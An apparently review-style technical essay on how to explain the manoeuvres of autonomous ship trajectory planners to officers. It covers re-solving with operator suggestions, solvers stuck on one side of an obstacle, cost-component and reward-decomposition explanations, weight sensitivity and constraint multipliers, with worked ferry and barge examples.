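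In their running example, two warehouse robots called Tom and Jerry move pallets between shelves. The plan has Tom preparing a shelf eight minutes in, long before Jerry needs it, and a user asks why Tom doesn't do it at least eight minutes later. In the new plan, Tom prepares the shelf at minute 17 and gets in Jerry's way, and the delivery finishes 7.5 minutes later than in the original plan, so the user can see why Tom was scheduled to start early.

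Any plan that satisfies an added constraint is also valid without it, so adding a constraint cannot improve on an optimal plan. If the planner returns a better plan when run with the constraint, its first plan was not optimal. This happened often in the harder test problems, even though the researchers generated their questions at random instead of aiming them at weak points. In one case, the extra constraint shortened a plan of about 256 time units by 85, or a third.

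If the second plan has a higher cost, that doesn't prove that the first plan was optimal or that the second is the best plan that follows the user's suggestion, because the second run can also miss the optimum. After a single new run, it is accurate to say "the best port turn found has a higher cost", but "a port turn has a higher cost" overstates the result.

Restrictions also need careful wording. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their method can satisfy a suggestion without really using it, for example by adding an action and immediately undoing it. If an officer asks for a port turn and the software requires only that the ferry turn to port at some point, a two-degree turn to port followed by the original turn to starboard would qualify. That trajectory would score almost the same as the proposal on the planner's objective, so the officer would learn nothing useful from comparing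 them. The restriction should instead specify the side on which the ferry passes the other vessel.

The restrictions usually added little computing time. Across 840 restricted problems from three planning domains, the median increase was below four seconds for each of the twelve original problems. The largest increase was 117 seconds, while another restriction made the planner 245 seconds faster. In 86 cases, the planner found no plan within the time limit, which was three minutes for most problems. A plan may still have existed in those cases, so the software should not report a timeout as "impossible". These were scheduling problems with discrete actions, and the times would not carry over to a ship.

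Krarup and colleagues also tried the system on 20 people, who imagined themselves working in the warehouse. Ten saw the two plans with the differences coloured and the costs highlighted, and the other ten saw only the plans. Median satisfaction was 4 out of 5 in the first group and 3 in the second. A second plan is evidently less useful when people have to find the differences themselves. But participants spent an average of more than 20 minutes on one plan, which is longer than a navigator has.

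### A solver that stops on the wrong side

Re-solving matters most when the planner has a local minimum. In a simple example, the planner chooses only the sideways offset $y$ from the route, in metres, positive to starboard. The cost is $y^2$. An anchored barge and the safety distance around it block every offset between −60 and 100.

The best choice is to pass at −60, which has a cost of 3,600. The best on the starboard side is 100, which has a cost of 10,000. If the solver starts at 150, the cost falls as it moves towards the route, until it reaches 100, where the blocked zone begins. Any small step from there either raises the cost or enters the zone, so the solver returns 100 without calculating the cost at −60.

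A solver can easily start on that side, for example if it starts from its previous answer. Say the radar first placed the blocked zone between −120 and 40, which made 40 metres to starboard the right choice. A better measurement then shifts the zone 60 metres to starboard, so it runs from −60 to 100. The old answer of 40 now lies inside the zone, closer to the starboard edge than to the port edge, so the solver moves out to 100.

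Passing to port has about a third of the cost of passing to starboard, so if the operator asks "why not pass to port?", it would be false to answer that port has a higher cost. The planner chose starboard because of where its search started, which a comparison of cost components cannot show. The operator should learn that the planner searched only the starboard side, and that passing to port would take the ship 60 metres off its route instead of 100.

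A rule penalty could change the result. If the engineers had added a penalty of 7,000 for passing to port, that side would cost 10,600 and "the other side costs more" would be true. With a penalty of 6,000, it would still be false. The software can determine which case applies only by calculating the best trajectory on the port side.

*Warm-Started Optimized Trajectory Planning for ASVs* (2019) reports that a solver for autonomous surface vehicles missed the global optimum when it started without a good initial guess. Starting from a path found by A\*, a method that searches a network of possible routes, improved both the run time and the result, but it also restricted the solver to one way around the obstacles. In a planner like this, A\* finds the shortest path, which determines the side on which the vessel passes each obstacle, and the solver then smooths the route. An explanation based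 only on the solver's costs would leave out the step that determined the side.

### Testing a trajectory the operator draws

Brandão and colleagues wrote an algorithm that lets the user sketch the expected trajectory $\xi_B$ by placing waypoints, then compares it with the planner's trajectory $\xi_A$ in four steps.

1. It tests $\xi_B$ against every constraint. If $\xi_B$ satisfies them all, it becomes the comparison trajectory $\xi_C$.
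2. If $\xi_B$ breaks a constraint, the software solves the problem again, starting from $\xi_B$ and adding a penalty for moving away from it:

$$\xi_C = \arg\min_{\xi}\; C[\xi] + \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \xi(t) - \xi_B(t) \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to all constraints}$$

Here $C$ is the planner's ordinary cost and $\alpha$ sets how closely the result should follow the sketch. The software reports that the sketch was not feasible and prompts the user to confirm whether they meant $\xi_C$.
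3. If $\xi_A$ has a lower cost than $\xi_C$, the software gives that as the reason.
4. Otherwise, it reports that the planner would have needed a starting point closer to $\xi_C$.

For the barge, suppose the officer sketches a pass at −50, which is 10 metres inside the blocked zone. The second step moves it to −60. The moved pass has a cost of 3,600, compared with 10,000, so the officer correctly learns that the starting point was the problem.

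Suppose the officer is more cautious and sketches a pass at −110. This is feasible, so the algorithm uses it unchanged. It costs 12,100, and the officer is told that the planner's trajectory costs less. That is true of the track they drew, but they will probably conclude that the port side is worse. The sketch that broke a constraint led to a better explanation because the algorithm sent only that one back to the solver. To fix this, the algorithm should run the solver from every sketch, feasible or not, with the ordinary cost and no penalty for moving away from the sketch. Starting from −110, the solver would reach −60.

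The last step also assumes, without testing, that the planner missed the better trajectory because of its starting point. A planner can also miss a trajectory with a lower objective value because it ran out of time. To confirm that the starting point was the cause, the software should run the original planner from $\xi_C$ and check whether it stays there.

### Four demonstrations and 29 roboticists

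Brandão and colleagues tested their methods on a simulated Toyota robot. In the first demonstration, the robot reaches for a handle along a curved path, and a hypothetical user asks why it doesn't approach from the front. The researchers deliberately sketched a frontal path with a small collision. The algorithm found a feasible path nearby and reported that the original curved path had a lower cost.

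In the second example, the robot fails to reach a water tap. The software solves the problem again with every combination of constraints, then looks for a collision-free result that has a low cost, drops few constraints and ends near the target. The resulting explanation is that the robot would have succeeded if the speed limit had been removed and the target had been moved 0.15 metres.

The third also begins with a failure. The robot has to move its arm from above a table to below it, and the solver fails to find a trajectory when its initial guess is a straight line between the two positions. The software tries random initial guesses until one works, then reports that the straight-line guess caused the failure.

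The fourth uses a planner that samples random positions and improves its path until its time runs out. After ten seconds, the planner has a path around one side of the table, but the user expected it to go around the other. The software runs the planner for longer and stops when the path is close to the one the user expected. That takes about 30 seconds, so the explanation is that the planner had too little time.

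Only the handle and the table with the ten-second limit involve comparing two trajectories. Neither produces the explanation needed for the barge, that the solver settled on one side although a trajectory with a lower objective value existed on the other. The researchers described that branch of the algorithm but did not demonstrate it.

They then showed the four explanations to 29 roboticists with a median of four years' experience in motion planning. Median satisfaction was 6 out of 7 for each explanation. The roboticists were neutral, with a median of 4, on whether the planners they already used gave satisfactory reasons for failure.

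The difference between 6 and 4 does not show an improvement, because the two numbers come from different questions. One was about four prepared examples and the other was about whatever planners the participants had used over the years. No participant saw the same failure both with and without an explanation. The participants were also very different from operators. *How experts explain motion planner output*, by Brandão, Canal and colleagues, reports on what appears to be the same questionnaire. Its 29 experts were mostly doctoral students, postdocs and university faculty, recruited through the researchers' own networks.

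More importantly, satisfaction does not show that an explanation is true. Someone who reads "the other side costs more" about the barge might well give it a 6 because it is short, clear and plausible. The questionnaire included no false explanations, so its results don't show whether even experts would notice one.

The experts' written comments are more useful than their scores. Three objected to the explanation based on computing time because a long run time is usually a symptom, and they wanted to know what made the other path hard to find. One asked how anyone could trust the explanation to be valid. For the handle, the experts wanted to see the trade-offs behind the lower cost. Most criticism of the random restarts was that the planner should have tried other starting points itself instead of failing and then explaining why.

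The same objection applies to the barge. If the software can find the pass at −60 in time to explain it, the planner could have found it in time to propose it. It is honest to tell an operator that the planner missed a better trajectory, but it is better to have a planner that rarely misses one.

### Computing both sides

Newer planners search both sides of a ship. A gradient-based solver cannot move from one side of a ship to the other once it has converged, so the planner in Lee (2026), *Multimodal Trajectory Planning for Surface Vehicles using Turning Circle-based Control Barrier Functions*, solves a separate problem for every combination of passing sides. With $M$ nearby ships there are $2^M$ combinations, so four ships give sixteen problems. The constraints in each problem set the passing side by keeping the turning circle on that side clear, so that the ship can still turn hard that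 way. The planner carries out the feasible trajectory with the lowest objective value. In simulated open-sea traffic, it succeeded more often and broke safety margins less often than planners that fixed the sides in advance.

Lee's aim was to avoid collisions and deadlocks, but the method also supplies what an explanation needs, because the planner has a trajectory and a cost for every combination of sides. With the barge, the planner would solve two problems, one for each side, and choose −60. The software could then truthfully report that the starboard side has a higher cost.

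The cost comparison still isn't always the reason. *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (Lee, Lee and Yoon, 2026) describes a version for vehicles in general that keeps its previous combination of sides unless another costs less by more than a set margin. The margin is 20% of the average of the two costs, with a minimum of 0.2 cost units. If the previous combination now costs 120 and the best one costs 100, the margin is 22, so the vehicle keeps the previous combination. To avoid switching back and forth, it can keep to a side that costs up to 22% more than the best, or a much larger percentage when the two costs average less than one unit. The correct explanation is then that changing sides would reduce the cost too little, not that the vehicle chose the lower-cost side.

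The drawback is computing time, which also worried some of the roboticists. With four obstacles, the full method took 35.5 milliseconds per round on sixteen parallel threads. Lee and colleagues trained a neural network to propose one combination, so that the planner solves at most two problems, one for the proposed combination and one for the combination already in use. This version took 18.6 milliseconds on a single thread and kept 93% of the full method's success rate in 100 simulated runs. It also makes the choice harder to explain, because up to fifteen of the sixteen combinations no longer have a cost, and the network's proposal becomes part of the reason the planner chose a side.

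This saving matters less for ships. The ferry's planner repeats its calculation every five seconds, and an explanation is needed only when someone wants to read it, so the software can compute alternatives in the background. At 35.5 milliseconds each, sixteen problems solved one after another would take less than 0.6 seconds. With six ships there would be 64 problems, taking about 2.3 seconds, and with ten ships there would be 1,024, taking about 36 seconds. These figures assume that a ship's problems are no harder than those in the simulation, which is optimistic for confined waters. But the officer is unlikely to ask about every combination. Answering "Why not pass the tanker on the other side?" requires solving only one more problem if the sides for the other ships stay the same.

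### Alternatives that flatter the choice

A listing planner chooses the trajectory with the lowest cost on its list, so any comparison within the list will favour that choice, but how convincing it looks depends on which alternative the software shows. The ferry's 30-degree turn looks obviously right compared with holding course, which gives a CPA of 200 metres, but much less so compared with staying on course at half speed. If the ferry could slow down at once, half speed would give a CPA of about 1180 metres, compared with 1007 for the turn, and no detour. The turn has the lower cost only because the planner's engineers penalised slowing down so heavily. An officer might disagree with that penalty, but is unlikely to think about it if the display shows only the turn and the nominal trajectory.

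*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) warns of this in general terms. The person giving an explanation may want to create trust, while the person receiving it wants to understand a surprising decision, and a malicious explainer can choose explanations that discourage people from contesting the decision. On a ship, a designer who wants operators to accept more proposals could have the same effect without intending to mislead anyone, by trying several ways of picking the alternative and settling on the one that makes the proposals look best.

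The selection rule of Jose and colleagues always takes the lowest-cost candidate with the named characteristic, but this is only a partial safeguard because the designer can still choose the characteristic. For the ferry, the proposal easily beats the best port turn, but its advantage over the best reduced-speed candidate is much smaller. One remedy is to find the best candidate for each characteristic and show by default the one whose total cost is closest to the proposal's. However, that candidate may be a slightly larger turn in the same direction, which does little to help the officer judge whether to turn at all. The default should therefore be a different kind of manoeuvre from the proposal, and the operator should be able to replace it.

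If a solving planner has searched only one side of the barge, every alternative it can offer lies on that side, and the 100-metre option will beat those at 130 or 150 metres each time. The display should then state that the planner has not checked the port side, so that the officer does not take these comparisons as evidence against the port side.

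## Naming the costs that decided the choice

To explain the choice of one trajectory over an alternative, the software must select which cost components to mention. Jose and colleagues find the components on which the chosen trajectory costs less and report only the one with the largest difference, to avoid overloading the operator. This works well when one component outweighs all the others, but if a higher cost on another component cancels most of that difference, the operator reads about a clear advantage when the two totals are almost equal.

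### The largest saving

The method assumes that the total cost is a plain sum. The version of the planner that Jose and colleagues use adds up seven components: collision risk, compliance with the COLREGs, a transition cost, deviation from the planned speed and from the planned course, and change from the previous speed and from the previous course. The saving on a component $f$ is

$$\Delta_f = f(S,\tau') - f(S,\tau^*)$$

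where $\tau^*$ is the chosen trajectory and $\tau'$ the alternative in situation $S$. A positive $\Delta_f$ favours the chosen trajectory, and a negative one favours the alternative. The software reports the component with the largest positive $\Delta_f$.

There is always such a component if the chosen trajectory has a strictly lower total $\phi$, because the savings and losses add up to the difference between the totals:

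$$\sum_{f \in F} \Delta_f = \phi(S,\tau') - \phi(S,\tau^*) > 0$$

If no component favoured the chosen trajectory, every term in the sum would be zero or negative, and the sum could not be positive. A positive sum therefore guarantees only that the chosen trajectory is better in some respect, and the reported advantage may still be smaller than the disadvantages.

Jose and colleagues assume that the alternative comes from the planner's own set of trajectories. The chosen trajectory has the lowest total cost in that set, so no alternative can have a lower one. An alternative can have the same total as the chosen trajectory, and if every cost component is also the same, there is no cost-based reason to report.

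The guarantee fails for trajectories outside the set. Suppose the ferry's proposed 30-degree turn has costs of 4 for collision risk, 9 for leaving the course and 3 for changing the command, a total of 16. An officer draws a 20-degree turn that isn't in the set, with costs of 6, 4 and 2, a total of 12. Under the rule, the software would give lower collision risk as the reason for the 30-degree turn, because that cost is 2 lower. The comparison is true, but the planner would have chosen the 20-degree turn if it had been in the set. If the drawn turn had also had a collision risk cost of 4, no component would favour the proposal and the software would have no reason to report, which would at least show that something was wrong. The software should therefore compare the totals before it looks for a reason.

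The guarantee can fail even among the listed trajectories. Johansen and colleagues describe a planner that accepts the nominal trajectory if its hazard is low enough, and looks for the least hazardous evasive manoeuvre only if it isn't. A ship may then hold its course although a small turn would have cost slightly less. The correct answer to "why not turn?" is that the hazard of holding course was below the threshold, which a comparison of cost components would not show.

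### Four candidates for the ferry

The following example uses invented costs for four of the ferry's candidates. These costs do not follow from the distances calculated earlier, which gave the 30-degree turn no collision cost.

| Candidate | Collision risk | COLREGs | Course deviation | Speed deviation | Change of command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starboard 30° (chosen) | 4 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 16 |
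| Nominal trajectory | 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Port 15° | 6 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 33 |
| Half speed | 5 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 19 |

Subtracting the costs of the chosen trajectory from those of each alternative gives the savings. Negative numbers are losses.

| Compared with | Collision risk | COLREGs | Course deviation | Speed deviation | Change of command | Total saving | Reason reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
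| Nominal trajectory | 56 | 10 | −9 | 0 | −3 | 54 | Lower collision risk |
| Port 15° | 2 | 20 | −4 | 0 | −1 | 17 | Follows the COLREGs |
| Half speed | 1 | 0 | −9 | 12 | −1 | 3 | Keeps speed |

Lower collision risk is a fair summary of why the ferry should turn rather than hold its course. It saves 56 against combined losses of 12, and knowing about the detour would be unlikely to change an officer's mind. Compliance with the COLREGs is likewise a fair summary of why the ferry should not turn to port, since it saves 20 against losses of 5.

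"Keeps speed" is a poor summary of the comparison with half speed. The turn's speed cost is 12 lower, but its course cost is 9 higher, and with the two small differences included its total is only 3 lower. If the engineers had set the speed weight 25% lower, half speed would cost 9 for speed deviation instead of 12, and both totals would be 16. With any lower weight, the planner would have slowed the ferry. A small change in the traffic data could also make the totals equal, by reducing the collision cost at half speed from 5 to 2.

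A near tie between two manoeuvres can still matter to the operator. Picking the slightly worse one loses very little by the planner's weights, but an officer may weigh the costs differently. For an officer who minds lost speed half as much as the engineers did, half speed has a cost of 13 and the turn still has a cost of 16. This officer would rather slow down, but cannot tell from "keeps speed" that slowing down was a serious option.

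The gap between the two totals is also smallest when the operator has to decide. Once the ferry has begun the turn, continuing it requires no change of command, so its total falls to 13. Switching to half speed would now mean changing both speed and course. If reversing a change costs as much as making it, that adds 2 + 3 = 5 and brings the total for half speed to 22. The gap has grown from 3 to 9, although the traffic and the officer's priorities have not changed.

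### When one saving is not enough

Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect rewards, poses the same problem with rewards in place of costs. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, splits the total reward into types that people can understand, such as fuel use and a safe landing, then compares two actions by subtracting their expected rewards type by type. Because the resulting list of differences can be long, the paper also defines a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation.

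To find it, the software adds up everything the chosen action loses. It then selects advantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds that total. These are the reasons in favour. Next, to find the losses that make all those reasons necessary, it adds up all the selected advantages except the smallest and finds the smallest set of losses whose total exceeds this sum.

For each of the ferry's three alternatives, one advantage is sufficient, and Jose and colleagues' rule gives the same one. The method then adds the largest loss, which is course deviation in all three cases. When the alternative is half speed, the explanation becomes "keeps speed, at the cost of leaving the course".

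One reason is not always enough to explain a choice. Suppose a 15-degree turn to starboard costs 10 for collision risk, 5 under the COLREGs because the other ship might not notice such a small turn, 2 for course deviation and 1 for the change of command, for a total of 18. The 30-degree turn costs 6 less for collision risk and 5 less under the COLREGs, but 7 more for course deviation and 2 more for the change of command, so the planner chooses it with a total of 16. Jose and colleagues' rule would report only the lower collision risk. But that reduction of 6 is less than the combined increases of 9, so without the COLREGs advantage the planner would have chosen the smaller turn. The minimal sufficient explanation contains both advantages, which add up to 11, and the higher cost for course deviation.

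A single reason is enough to explain the choice between two trajectories only when the largest saving exceeds the sum of all the losses. The software already has these numbers, so checking this takes no extra simulation.

A close choice can still pass the test. Against half speed, the saving on speed is 12, which exceeds 10, so the minimal sufficient explanation is "speed, at the cost of course". The explanation would be the same if the saving were 120. The method finds which components matter but not by how much, so the software would have to report a near tie separately.

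*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several later studies that build on this decomposition, some of which just display the values of all the components. A planner that lists its candidates has an advantage over most of these systems because it calculates each component directly, while a learning system has to estimate them. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that one well-known training method produced component values that did not match what the software then did.

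### Stating what the choice gives up

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, focus the explanation on what an alternative plan would make worse. Their example is a robot crossing a building. As in the ferry's planner, the total cost is a weighted sum, here of travel time, the expected number of collisions with obstacles, and intrusion into private areas. Each explanation follows a template: another plan would improve certain objectives by stated amounts but worsen others by stated amounts, and the improvement is not worth the deterioration.

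The method also determines which alternatives to show. For each objective, the software looks for the lowest-cost plan that improves it by at least a set amount. The alternatives are Pareto-optimal, meaning no other plan is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If no plan can improve an objective, the software reports that its value is already the best possible.

Among the four candidates in the table, the ferry's proposal has the best values for collision risk, the COLREGs and speed. Only course deviation and change of command could be improved, and half speed improves either at the lowest total cost. The method would therefore identify the near tie without anyone asking about it. The officer would read that slowing down would keep the ferry on its course but increase the speed cost and slightly raise the collision risk.

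If the list also includes the 15-degree starboard turn, a small minimum improvement would lead the software to compare two turns in the same direction. Sukkerd and colleagues anticipate this problem and suggest requiring a larger improvement. If the course cost had to fall by at least 8, the software would again use half speed as the comparison. The researchers leave open how to set the minimum for a particular application.

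The researchers tested the explanations on 106 people recruited online, excluding seven for invalid answers. Each participant received a set of prices, such as one dollar per second of travel time, and had to judge whether the robot's plan was the best available at those prices. The robot had planned with the same priorities in half of the scenarios and with different ones in the rest. A control group of 49 saw the plan on a map, with its travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. The other 50 also saw one to three alternatives with trade-off explanations.

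The odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times as high with the explanations, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.03 to 7.12. Sukkerd and colleagues also describe this group as 3.8 times "more likely to be correct", which overstates the effect because odds are not probabilities. Converting their regression coefficients into probabilities for a typical participant and question gives a clearer picture:

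| Robot's priorities | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the participant's | 68% | 89% |
| Different | 44% | 75% |

Explanations also raised confidence by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4. Whether the priorities matched had no detectable effect on confidence, so people without explanations were about as confident in the mismatched scenarios, where they were usually wrong, as in the matched ones.

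The mismatched scenarios resemble the situation of an officer who weighs lost speed differently from the planner's engineers, so their results are the best evidence that stating the losses helps people notice such a difference. However, the control group saw no alternatives, so the benefit may have come from seeing other plans rather than from the sentences about trade-offs. The study also had no group that saw the same alternatives with only the largest saving, which would be needed to test Jose and colleagues' rule. Finally, participants could use a calculator and had exact prices for everything, whereas navigators have no price for a degree of course deviation.

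### How much detail people can use

If stating one loss helps, showing every component might help more. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* with 124 people with no background in AI. They watched software play a simple strategy game and tried to predict its next move at 14 points. One group saw bars showing six types of reward for each possible action, another saw maps of the features the software was responding to, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

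Participants who had seen the bars, with or without the maps, gave better descriptions of how the software made its decisions. Eight people, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the software wrongly predicted large penalties for attacking its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. Giving a single reason per move would probably have hidden this fault, because these penalties rarely decided between two moves.

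But the group with both displays ran out of time 17 times, even with at least eight minutes for each decision. The other three groups combined ran out 10 times. At three of the 14 points, the group with both displays made the least accurate predictions and the group with neither made the most accurate ones. The overload came from bars and maps together, so it isn't evidence that five cost components would be too many, but it does suggest caution with an officer who has six minutes in total.

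People can also see all the numbers and still misjudge priorities that are close in value. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked people to work out the priorities of simulated drivers and Pacman players. Bars showing each reward component improved answers in both tasks, among the 127 people analysed for driving and the 159 for Pacman. One driver had close priorities, receiving 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Even with the bars, participants identified its priorities correctly only 44% of the time when they saw ordinary situations and 55% when they saw specially selected ones, compared with 18% and 26% without the bars.

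These participants were inferring general priorities from several situations, which is harder than comparing two totals. Still, the result is a reason to have the software display a message that a choice was close, instead of expecting the operator to notice it from a chart. Satisfaction scores would not reveal the problem either. In the driving task, participants were about equally satisfied with and without the bars, although the bars clearly improved their answers.

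The evidence for making explanations selective is weaker than it looks. In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) showed 100 people routes on three grid maps, each with seven kinds of explanation. The selective ones described only the critical squares, where the best and worst moves led to substantially different results. In the paper's example, moving east from one square left an expected distance of about 5.7 squares to the destination, while moving south left about 9.7, allowing for a 10% chance that the robot stays where it is.

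Participants spent less time on the selective explanations than on descriptions of the whole route, but rated their own understanding lower. More of them preferred the full description (57.7%) than the selective one (26.3%). Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that contrastive explanations reduce the burden on users, and the shorter times support this.

Their selection removed squares from a route, whereas Jose and colleagues remove components from a cost comparison. The visible gaps in the route may alone explain why people disliked it. Another of Chen and colleagues' results is closer to the ferry case. Adding "because it leads to the shortest route" to a single move increased both understanding and trust, while adding "because it leads to the most flexible future route" increased understanding but hardly affected trust. So the content of reasons matters as well as their number, and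 people may trust a reason more when it is obviously connected to the goal.

None of these studies compared one cost component with two, and none used navigators. Jose and colleagues' four mariners did, but everyone saw the same one-reason format. Their answers suggested that even this increased the workload. The sensible course is to let the comparison determine the length. For the nominal trajectory and the port turn, one reason is enough because the losses are small. For half speed, the explanation needs the saving, the main loss and a warning that the choice was close:

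> Turning keeps the ferry at full speed but takes it off course. Slowing to half speed was almost as good under the planner's current settings.

### What a component can hide

How clear a reason is depends on what engineers include in the cost component behind it. Suppose they had combined course deviation and speed deviation into a single cost for departing from the plan. Compared with half speed, the turn would lower this cost by 12 − 9 = 3, and the software would report that a 30-degree turn keeps the ferry closer to its plan, which is arithmetically correct but useless as an explanation. Septon and colleagues similarly suggest that decomposing rewards may be useful only to the extent that the components mean something to the user.

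In some planners, the cost of breaking the COLREGs cannot be separated from the cost of collision risk. The planner in *Short-term ASV Collision Avoidance with Static and Moving Obstacles* (2019), for example, penalises trajectories that enter lopsided regions around each vessel. A trajectory that breaks the manoeuvring rules needs more clearance to stay outside these regions. *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019) describes the same kind of region.

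With such a planner, a port turn that passes 700 metres ahead of another ship could cost more than a starboard turn that passes 600 metres behind it. The starboard turn's largest reduction would be in the cost of closeness to other vessels, but software that described this as "keeps a greater distance" would be wrong, because the starboard turn passes 100 metres closer. To find out how much of the reduction came from the rules, the software would have to recalculate the cost with regions of the same size on every side.

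Johansen and colleagues' original formula raises a different problem because it counts only the vessel with the highest sum of collision cost and rule penalty. Suppose a trajectory has a collision cost of 20 with one ship and breaks no rule there. With another ship, it has a collision cost of 5 and a rule penalty of 10. The formula keeps the 20 and drops the 15, so the total includes no rule penalty even though the trajectory breaks a rule. An explanation that the COLREGs made no difference would describe the choice accurately, but an officer who reads it may wrongly conclude that the trajectory complies with them.

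### Reasons that depend on the weights

Both of the 2019 papers with lopsided regions call the weights in their cost functions "tuning parameters", meaning that engineers adjust them until the vessel behaves well. Johansen and colleagues similarly write that conflicting objectives require "a sound compromise". The ferry's values of 12 units for half speed and 9 for a 30-degree turn likewise come from engineers' choices rather than from the ferry's situation.

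A cost comparison can therefore fully explain a choice without justifying it. Given the planner's weights, "keeps speed" is the correct reason it chose the turn. Whether the ferry should turn depends on whether those weights are right for this crossing, which the comparison does not show.

The software can, however, calculate how much depends on a particular weight. Let $D$ be the total saving, and suppose the engineers lower the weight on component $f$ by a fraction $r$. The total saving falls by $r\Delta_f$, so the two trajectories tie when

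$$r = \frac{D}{\Delta_f}$$

For the component reported in each comparison, this gives:

| Compared with | Component reported | Calculation | Reduction in weight that produces a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal trajectory | Collision risk | 54 / 56 | 96% |
| Port 15° | COLREGs | 17 / 20 | 85% |
| Half speed | Speed deviation | 3 / 12 | 25% |

People can disagree widely about the importance of collision risk and still agree that the ferry should not hold its course. But a modest disagreement about the importance of speed is enough to remove the preference for turning over slowing down. Raising the weight on course deviation by a third would also remove it, because turning's overall saving of 3 is a third of the 9 it loses on course deviation. Unlike the raw difference of 3, these percentage changes in weight stay the same if engineers multiply every cost by ten, so the software could use them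 to decide when to warn that a choice was close.

This kind of calculation finds what decision analysts call a weight stability interval, which *Weight stability intervals for multi-criteria decision analysis* (2026) defines as the range of values for one weight within which the ranking of the options stays the same. For the ferry's four candidates, the interval for the speed weight runs from 0.75 to about 2.17 times its present value. Above the upper limit, half speed would rank below the port turn. An operator needs only the lower limit, because a change in the order of the rejected manoeuvres does not affect the proposal.

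The calculation covers one weight at a time and is exact only when the cost is proportional to the weight. Other tuning choices can matter more. In Johansen and colleagues' risk factor, a pass at a fifth of the safety distance has 625 times the risk of a pass at the full safety distance if the exponent is 4, and 25 times if it is 2. Changing the exponent would alter every comparison that involves collision risk.

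A weight that looks arbitrary may also reflect good practice. One mariner in Jose and colleagues' study thought alternatives with reduced speed were unnecessary, because ships rarely slow down to avoid a collision unless they absolutely have to. A heavy penalty for slowing down makes the planner behave as this mariner would expect. In that case, "navigators seldom slow down in this situation" would explain the turn better than "keeps speed". But the planner stores only the penalty, so engineers would have to record their reasons for the weights when they choose them.

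The weights affect the choice unless the chosen trajectory is at least as good as the alternative on every component. Each of the ferry's three alternatives keeps closer to the planned course than the chosen trajectory does, so the weights matter in all three comparisons. An officer on watch cannot retune the planner with six minutes left, but can reject a proposal that depends on a weight they disagree with. If officers keep rejecting turns that score only slightly better than half speed, the engineers have good reason to reconsider the speed weight.

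## Explaining manoeuvres forced by limits or by forecasts

Comparing costs explains a choice between two trajectories only if both satisfy the constraints. In the barge example, the solver's trajectory passes 100 metres to starboard of the route and has a cost of 10,000, while staying on the route has a cost of zero. The ship turns despite the higher cost because staying on the route would break the clearance around the barge, which is written as a constraint and so does not appear in the cost.

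Jose and colleagues did not face this problem because all seven terms in their planner are costs and their test encounters had no grounding hazards. No shoal or fairway edge ruled out an alternative. For the barge, their method would find no component on which the chosen trajectory scores better than the straight one, so it would give no reason for the choice.

A comparison alone can also fail to explain the timing. "Lower collision risk" correctly explains why the ferry turns, but an officer who sees two ships far apart on the radar may still wonder why it has to turn now.

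### What a multiplier measures

Many solvers return a number for each constraint, called a multiplier, or a shadow price in economics. It is the rate at which the lowest achievable cost falls as the limit becomes looser. On the starboard side of the barge, the problem is

$$\min_y \; y^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y \ge 100$$

and the solution is $y = 100$. To find the multiplier $\lambda$, add the constraint to the cost at a price of $\lambda$ per metre:

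$$L(y,\lambda) = y^2 + \lambda(100 - y)$$

At the solution, the slope of $L$ with respect to $y$ is zero, so $2y - \lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 200$ per metre. As a check, relaxing the limit to 99 metres lowers the cost from 10,000 to 9,801, a reduction of 199. This is slightly less than 200 because the cost curve flattens towards the route. The difference grows with larger changes. Relaxing the limit by 50 metres lowers the cost by 7,500, while the estimate from the multiplier is 10,000.

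Suppose that the fairway ends 150 metres to starboard. The solution stays at 100 metres, so the fairway edge has a multiplier of zero, and removing it would not change the trajectory. The multipliers therefore distinguish the limit that forced the manoeuvre from one that is only nearby. An edge with a multiplier of zero can still matter to the officer, because if a new radar measurement moved the barge's zone 60 metres to starboard, there would be no room left on that side.

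A multiplier of 200 per metre is of little use to an operator because it is in the planner's own cost units. Its size also depends on the unit engineers choose for the limit, since 200 per metre is 200,000 per kilometre. If software compares the multipliers for a limit in metres and a limit in knots and reports the larger, the result may only reflect the choice of units. A better message would name the limit and the room beyond it: "The barge's 100 m clearance sets this track. The fairway edge is 50 m further out."

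The process industries already use multipliers in this way. Siang and O'Connor (2025), in *Explainable LP-MPC*, describe plants where staff ask why the optimiser is cutting the feed rate, and where operators may switch off the entire controller if they get no good answer. Their method splits each multiplier into contributions from the inputs that still have room to move, such as a steam flow, and pairs each binding limit with one input. They worked out these pairings for every minute of a 200-day period on a controller with 30 inputs. Three pairings per input covered over 99% of what they observed, so rare ones stand out, such as an input holding a limit it had held only 0.001% of the time.

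A ship's software could keep a similar record and alert the officer when a limit that rarely matters, such as a depth contour, has determined the track. Siang and O'Connor did not test whether operators benefit from this, and they acknowledge that the pairings have no accepted ground truth.

To answer the officer's question "why not pass on the other side?", the software has to solve for the port side as well, because the multiplier does not depend on the port side's cost. The multiplier is the slope of the cost at the starboard limit, and it would be 200 whether the port pass had a cost of 3,600, as it does here, or 90,000. The two sides would have equal costs if the starboard limit moved from 100 to 60 metres, but the multiplier describes only small changes around the solution already found.

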